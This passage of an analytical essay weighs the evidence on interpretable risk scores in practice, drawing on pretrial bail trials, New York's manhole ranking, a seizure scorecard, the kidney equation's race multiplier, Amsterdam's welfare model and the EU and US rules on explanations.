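Reading a model and auditing its predictions catch different faults. An audit by race and sex would have exposed the bar-exam rule at once, because the model predicted that every Black man would fail. An audit would also have shown the gap in the redlining example, where a reader might have thought that neighbourhood was a harmless input. But it would take a reader who knows lending to explain that gap.

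### A published score in real courts

The strongest evidence about professionals comes from trials of the Public Safety Assessment, the points score that Wang and colleagues tested on records from Kentucky. Its nine inputs are age and eight facts about a person's criminal history. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags people with a higher risk of violence. Each court system then uses its own formula to turn these scores into a recommendation.

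In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person without payment or require cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers gave commissioners the score in a randomly chosen half of hearings.

The researchers could not count mistakes directly, because nobody knows whether a person who had to pay bail would have behaved well without it. Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose that 75 of every 100 people in each half would stay out of trouble if released without payment. Commissioners without the score release 60 of these 75 without payment, and commissioners with the score release 58, so they impose unnecessary bail on 15 and 17 people respectively. The researchers can count the 60 and the 58 but not the 75. Since the 75 is the same in both halves on average, they can still conclude that the score led to two more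 unnecessary bail decisions per 100 people.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) applied this reasoning to interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The score did not significantly change the accuracy of decisions, either overall or for white, non-white, male or female arrestees separately. They also estimated that replacing the commissioner with the recommendation would have led to more unnecessary bail, particularly for non-white arrestees, although race is not an input.

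The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), confirms that commissioners paid some attention to the score. When a person's risk of new crime was scored at 5, commissioners who saw the score released 45% without payment, compared with 58% when they didn't see it. But the score did not significantly change missed court dates, days in jail, measures of racial fairness or the share of people accused of a new crime, which was 28% with the score and 27% without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an analysis of preliminary data, had also found no substantial effect on racial differences. It suggested, however, that the score widened a gap between the sexes, because commissioners became more lenient towards women and stricter with high-risk men.

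Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of effect. The score did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If bail influenced so few people, even a perfectly clear and accurate score could have prevented little crime.

A trial in four Utah counties had a different result. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests there. The table shows the percentage of cases in each place where the decision matched the recommendation.

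| Decision | Dane, without score | Dane, with score | Utah, without score | Utah, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, as recommended | 54.1 | 57.3 | 13.3 | 18.0 |
| Release, against the recommendation | 20.7 | 17.1 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Bail, against the recommendation | 9.4 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 46.1 |
| Bail, as recommended | 15.8 | 18.2 | 29.0 | 30.3 |

In both places, seeing the score raised agreement with it by about six percentage points. In Dane County, the share of people who got cash bail stayed at about 25%. In Utah it fell from about 82% to 76%, because judges there were much harsher than the recommendations. So the effect of a published score also depends on the people who receive it and on the local formula.

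Whether Utah's decisions improved depends on how one weighs the harm of bail against the harm of crime. Imai and colleagues find that the case for showing judges the score generally grows stronger as more weight is given to the harm of bail. They also criticise the score for predicting only what a person will do if released. Two people may be equally likely to reoffend, but bail might prevent one from doing so and make no difference to the other. A judge who understands every point in the score may still not know which of them bail would stop.

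*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on such tools, concludes that they have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The two trials show that giving professionals a short, published score is not enough to make their decisions more accurate or fairer. Both trials compared a simple score with no score, so they don't show whether a black box would have done better or worse.

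### Review before use

Supporters of readable models can reply that most of the benefit comes earlier, when experts examine a model before anyone uses it. A reviewer can spend days looking for faults, which a commissioner deciding one case at a hearing has little time to do. The apartment experiments lend this reply some support. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose their unusual apartments by reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. They therefore also knew which apartments needed the warning that helped participants in the fourth experiment.

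The doctors who recognised the asthma pattern and the engineers who used simple models to repair the power grid data did the same kind of work. But these reports come from people who built the models, and they don't show how many faults the reviewers missed. In a direct test, researchers would plant known faults in a model and give some experts a readable version and others a black box with explanations. They would then count how many faults each group found in the same time, and how many sound parts of the model it wrongly changed. The human resources employees' results suggest that having a relevant job is not enough to make someone a good reviewer. Spending more time may help, but the participants chose how long to spend, so the more careful ones may have worked more slowly.

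If the reply is right, a bank should give the formula to its reviewers and to applicants who want to contest a refusal, but need not show it to loan officers for every decision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest hiding a model's details until the user asks for them.

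## Records of deployed systems and the rules that govern them

Experts who repair a readable model before its release rarely publish what they found. A few deployed systems have a public record, including a ranking of New York's manholes, a hospital score for seizures, an equation for kidney function and a welfare model in Amsterdam. Most accounts of the manhole ranking and the seizure score were written by their builders or the builders' employers, while journalists investigated the welfare model. Four cases chosen because they have public records can't show how often readable models succeed.

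### The New York power grid

Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, in *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid*, describe a project that Columbia University and the electricity company Con Edison began in 2004. One of its tasks was to rank manholes by their risk of a fire or explosion, which usually starts when the insulation on a low-voltage cable breaks down. The model gave each manhole a score f(x), a weighted sum of facts about it. To find the weights, the team minimised

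sum over manholes k without an event of (sum over manholes i with an event of exp(−(f(xᵢ) − f(xₖ))))^p

The inner sum is large when a safe manhole ranks above dangerous ones. A larger power p gives the worst of these mistakes more weight. If the inner sum is 3 for one safe manhole and 1 for another, the first counts three times as much when p is 1 and 81 times as much when p is 4. The method therefore puts the most weight on accuracy at the top of the list, where repair crews would start.

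The team also used knowledge of how cables fail and how the company kept its records. Engineers first wanted predictions for the next 60 days, but insulation can take months or years to break down, so the team chose one year. The codes dispatchers entered for the type of trouble were a poor guide to how serious an event was, so the team judged seriousness from the text of the dispatchers' notes.

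Neutral cables, which serve as a ground, posed the same kind of problem as asthma in the pneumonia records. Crews often added more of them to a manhole after a serious event. The cable records showed only the recent state of the network, so a high share of neutral cables was often the result of a past event rather than a sign of a future one, and the team left this input out.

Most of the work went into repairing the data. Dispatchers had written "service box" in at least 38 ways. When the team first tried to match cables to manholes, it could match only about half of the cable records. It raised the share to about three quarters by correcting spellings and area codes and by using the limited length of these cables. The team then charted the cable lengths and found more errors, because about 5% of the matched cables were too long to be real.

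Engineers also checked individual manholes. *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) presents a tool that gave the reasons for a manhole's rank. The team used it to find outliers and inputs that only seemed predictive. Before the tool existed, studying one manhole took days.

The team then ranked all 27,212 manholes in the Bronx without using any data from 2009, and compared the list with that year's events. Of the 18 manholes that had a serious event, 8 were in the top 10% of the list and 10 were in the top 20%. A random list would have about 2 in the top 10% and 4 in the top 20% on average. The ranking did much better than chance, but with only 18 manholes to count, the long-run share in the top 10% could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 69%. AIhub's *AAAI2022 invited talk Cynthia Rudin on interpretable machine learning* (2022) reports that acting on the top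 10% could have reduced events by up to 44%. To achieve that, Con Edison would have had to inspect 2,721 manholes and prevent all eight events.

Rudin wrote in 2018 that algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data. In her 2026 interview with AIhub, however, she called her first attempt with a black box "a disaster" and said the simple models became much more accurate than the black boxes. Both accounts can be true if the later improvement came from repairing the data. The 2012 paper supports this reading, since it credits cleaning and processing the data and says any reasonable algorithm should do well afterwards.

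The project also ranked feeders, the high-voltage cables that supply each district. That model started from about 300 inputs, too many to keep in mind, so it was readable because its inputs were meaningful, not because its formula was short. The 15% of feeders that the system ranked as most at risk accounted for less than 30% of failures in 2005 and more than 60% by 2008.

The number of failures the project prevented is harder to estimate. The share of summer days on which a district's network had no failures rose from about a fifth in 2002 to about a third in 2009, but Con Edison was replacing equipment throughout, and the feeder ranking went online only in July 2008. The project's clearest effect on practice was a change in how Con Edison tested feeders with high voltage, which it did to provoke hidden faults before they caused trouble. To estimate the test's causal effect, the researchers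 compared tested feeders with untested ones at similar risk. They found no benefit from the direct-current version, and the company switched to other versions.

Con Edison was using the Manhattan manhole ranking by 2010 to help prioritise repairs. In T&D World's *Manhole Safety* (2019), two of its managers describe a later strategy of adding sensors, latching covers and replacing cable types with high failure rates, but they don't mention the ranking. The project is good evidence that engineers can use readable models to correct records, but there is no public count of the explosions it prevented.

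### A seizure score that doctors can memorise

Patients with brain injuries can have seizures that nobody notices without an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous recording is expensive, and specialists have to read the results. Doctors had no validated method for combining the known warning signs into a single score, so Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) set out to provide one in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*.

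The result was 2HELPS2B, a whole-number score from the same family of methods as the sleep-apnea scorecard. Its name is a mnemonic for its six items. Five of them, including a past seizure and certain patterns in the recording, add 1 point each, and brief runs of rhythmic discharges add 2. Doctors supplied the list of possible warning signs from their knowledge of seizures, while the small whole numbers make the score easier to read. QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score* lists the risk of a seizure within 72 hours at each score, and how long doctors need to record to bring the risk of missing one below 5%.

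| Score | Risk of seizure | Recording needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 hour |
| 1 | 12% | 12 hours |
| 2 | 27% | 24 hours |
| 3 | 50% | 24 hours |
| 4 | 73% | 24 hours |
| 5 | 88% | 24 hours |
| 6 or 7 | over 95% | 24 hours |

For a score s, the risks follow the formula

1 / (1 + exp(3 − s))

so each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. The score therefore rules out interactions between the warning signs, which is a strong assumption. The researchers tested the score on about 2,000 new cases and found that it worked well, according to Kingery, in *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, an article from Duke University, where Rudin works.

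Kingery also reports that after two hospitals had used the score for a year, recording time per patient had fallen by 63.6% and the hospitals had saved $6.1 million. The shorter recordings freed enough capacity to monitor nearly three times as many patients (1 / 0.364 = 2.7). The article mentions no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. Its title refers to saving lives, but it gives no count of lives saved.

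Recording times also fell at other hospitals. At a Texas hospital system that added the score to its electronic records in January 2025, average recording time for low-risk patients fell by 22.5%, according to *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*. This doesn't contradict the larger figure, because it covers only low-risk patients. *Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU* describes a study of 235 patients, 57% of whom scored 0. Before doctors had the score, they recorded low-risk and moderate-risk patients for similar lengths of time. Afterwards, recording times fell in every group, but the drop was significant only in the low-risk group. The hospital had also introduced a daily conversation between the treating doctor and the specialist who read the recordings, which alone might have shortened recording times.

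The Texas study reports that no low-risk patient had a seizure. This evidence is reassuring but incomplete, because doctors detect these seizures with the same recordings that they stop when the score is low. To measure the harm from missed seizures, researchers would have to record some low-risk patients for longer or compare how patients fare later.

2HELPS2B changed practice much more clearly than the published risk score did in Dane County's courts. One likely reason is that doctors can use it directly to decide how long to record. A score of 0 leads to a shorter recording, whereas a judge who sees a defendant's risk of reoffending still has to guess whether bail would reduce it. The hospital studies show that a short score can be useful, but they don't show that its readability made the difference, because none of them compared 2HELPS2B with a black-box model.

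### The race multiplier in the kidney equation

Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by how fast they filter blood. Measuring this directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. An equation published in 2009, which became standard in the United States, used the patient's creatinine, age and sex, and multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. An equation from 1999 had a similar multiplier.

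In the data behind the equations, Black participants had higher measured kidney filtration than others with the same creatinine, age and sex. Researchers suggested this was because Black people had more muscle on average, but the evidence was weak. The multiplier therefore encoded a pattern with no established cause and applied it to everyone a clinic had recorded as Black.

Anyone could calculate the effect on a patient. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated filtration rate falls to 20. For a patient whose creatinine, age and sex gave a rate of 18, the waiting time could begin. If the patient was Black, the equation gave

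18 × 1.159 = 20.9

and the patient had to wait until the kidneys got worse. Many laboratories printed both results on the same report, one of them labelled for African Americans.

Medical students and doctors used this arithmetic to challenge the equation. The equation was public, so they didn't have to reconstruct it, as researchers did with COMPAS's secret formula. Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, dropped the multiplier in 2017, and others followed. In 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which recommended a new equation without race in September 2021.

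Deleting the multiplier without changing the rest of the equation would have replaced one error with a larger one. The developers of the new equation compared the estimates with directly measured filtration rates and reported these median errors.

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
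| 2021, fitted again without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The outcome here was a physical measurement, not a clerk's opinion, so this case differs from the loan example, where removing race and its proxies gave the fair rate. Removing race from this equation spreads the error across both groups. The task force therefore also recommended wider use of cystatin C, a second substance in the blood that depends less on muscle. An equation with both substances and no race term is more accurate than one with creatinine alone, so better measurement reduced a conflict that no choice of formula could remove.

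For Black patients, a lower estimate can mean earlier diagnosis and referral to a specialist. It can also lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a drug or rule someone out as a kidney donor. The most concrete benefit has been in transplants. The national transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to find Black patients whom the old equation had delayed and credit them with the lost waiting time. By the spring of 2024, more than 14,000 patients had been credited with an average of about two years. Hospitals could recalculate the estimates from old blood tests because the formula was public and short.

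Because the formula was readable, the fault was easy to find, debate and correct years later. But the multiplier had been visible since 1999, and the profession took 22 years to replace it. Many doctors had seen it and accepted that it reflected a biological difference.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. An investigator can demand bank statements and visit an applicant's home, so a mistaken flag does harm even if the city later pays the benefit. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model as an explainable boosting machine, the type of GAM that Wang and colleagues tested in Kentucky. It had 15 inputs and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists data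 about income, assets, housing and earlier benefits. The inputs did not include nationality or sex, though the designers knew that some might act as proxies for them.

The city trained the model on past investigations, using staff judgments of whether each application had deserved investigation as labels. It admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation. The training data also differed from ordinary applications, since more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while staff normally flagged only about 7% of people.

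To see why this matters, suppose that exactly half of the training cases and 7% of ordinary ones deserve investigation, and that the two samples are otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27 in the training data. Among ordinary applications, the odds are

1.27 × 0.07 / 0.93 ≈ 0.096

which is a chance of about 9%. A cut-off that looks like "more likely than not" would then flag many people who had done nothing wrong.

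The first version treated groups differently, and which groups it disadvantaged depended on the measure. In these figures from Lighthouse Reports, a flag counts as wrong if city staff found nothing worth investigating.

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
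| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. In training, it gave more weight to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants who hadn't, and less weight to the opposite cases. Before this change, people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. Afterwards the difference nearly disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other people grew.

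The city then tried the corrected model on live applications in the summer of 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city had hoped to investigate fewer applications and reject a higher share of those it investigated. Investigations increased instead, and the model was hardly better than staff at finding applications that deserved investigation. In November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project. It had concluded that the system was still neither fair nor effective, according to an account published by the Pulitzer Center.

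Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was too low, which the city could easily have raised. It found no such simple cause for the reversed bias. The correction had been fitted to past cases, so the same weights might not suit new applicants. The city ran the journalists' tests itself to protect applicants' privacy, and could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

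Smart Check is strong evidence that a readable model isn't necessarily fair. It is only weak evidence against building knowledge of the data-generating process into a model, because the city did little of that. The city restricted the model to curves that staff could read, but didn't reliably know how its labels differed from the truth. The case also doesn't show that a black box would have done better with the same labels.

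People found the bias by comparing results across groups, not by reading the model's curves. The city's openness helped more than the model's form did, because the city gave the journalists its code and documents immediately, whereas they had spent more than a year fighting for similar material elsewhere. But openness has limits. The city's register lists Smart Check as out of use, but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than staff do on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot had undermined that claim two years before the city last edited the page.

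### What the law requires

Rudin proposed banning black-box models in some high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The main European and American rules on such decisions instead give people a right to an explanation or to reasons, and let the lender or public body choose the model.

Rudin complained in 2018 that European data protection law did not make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled part of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The scoring company told her that it had weighted certain personal data equally, and sent her information that suggested her credit was very good.

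The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let her see which of her data the company used and how. The company must provide it even if the calculation is complex. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step is not enough, because most people couldn't follow either. A bank with a readable model would therefore still have to explain it in plain words.

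The words "actually applied" support Rudin's demand for faithful explanations. An account that merely imitates a black box's predictions, perhaps with different inputs, would be hard to defend under that wording. But the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Rudin considers inadequate, which a company can produce for a black box.

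Under the judgment, a company that says an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A country may not automatically deny access when a trade secret is at stake. These rules weaken the commercial obstacle that Rudin described, though the public may still never see the model.

These rights apply to decisions based solely on automated processing. According to Amsterdam's register entry, several employees reviewed each flagged application and there was "no automated decision-making". A system like Smart Check may therefore fall outside the judgment even if its flags strongly influence who is investigated.

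As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act classes systems for credit scoring and for deciding on welfare benefits as high-risk. Their providers must examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation, and make the system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output. Those organisations must assign trained people to oversee the system. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final choice.

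A bank could meet these duties with a black box and suitable tools for interpreting it. Under the Act, most of the duties were to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as lending and welfare. It did not propose requiring interpretable models.

American lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. In 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that this duty still applies when lenders use an algorithm too complex for them to understand.

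The official commentary on the regulation describes a method that suits scorecards. The lender compares the applicant's points on each input with the average among people who only just qualified, and reports the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for debt, 20 for payment history and 30 for income, and the averages are 25, 24 and 28. The lender would give as its main reasons debt, where she is 15 points short, and payment history, where she is 4 short. If the model is a black box, the lender has to estimate each input's contribution using a tool such as SHAP, and different tools may give different reasons.

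The reasons can still give very little detail. The commentary says that listing more than four is unlikely to help an applicant, and that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short. Rudin's objection to incomplete explanations also applies to these notices.

Her weaker proposal, that organisations should report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, has no direct equivalent in these rules either. The AI Act comes closest, because the technical documentation it requires must give the reasons for the main design choices. But this documentation goes to regulators, not the public, and the Act does not require a company to try an interpretable model before it chooses a black box.
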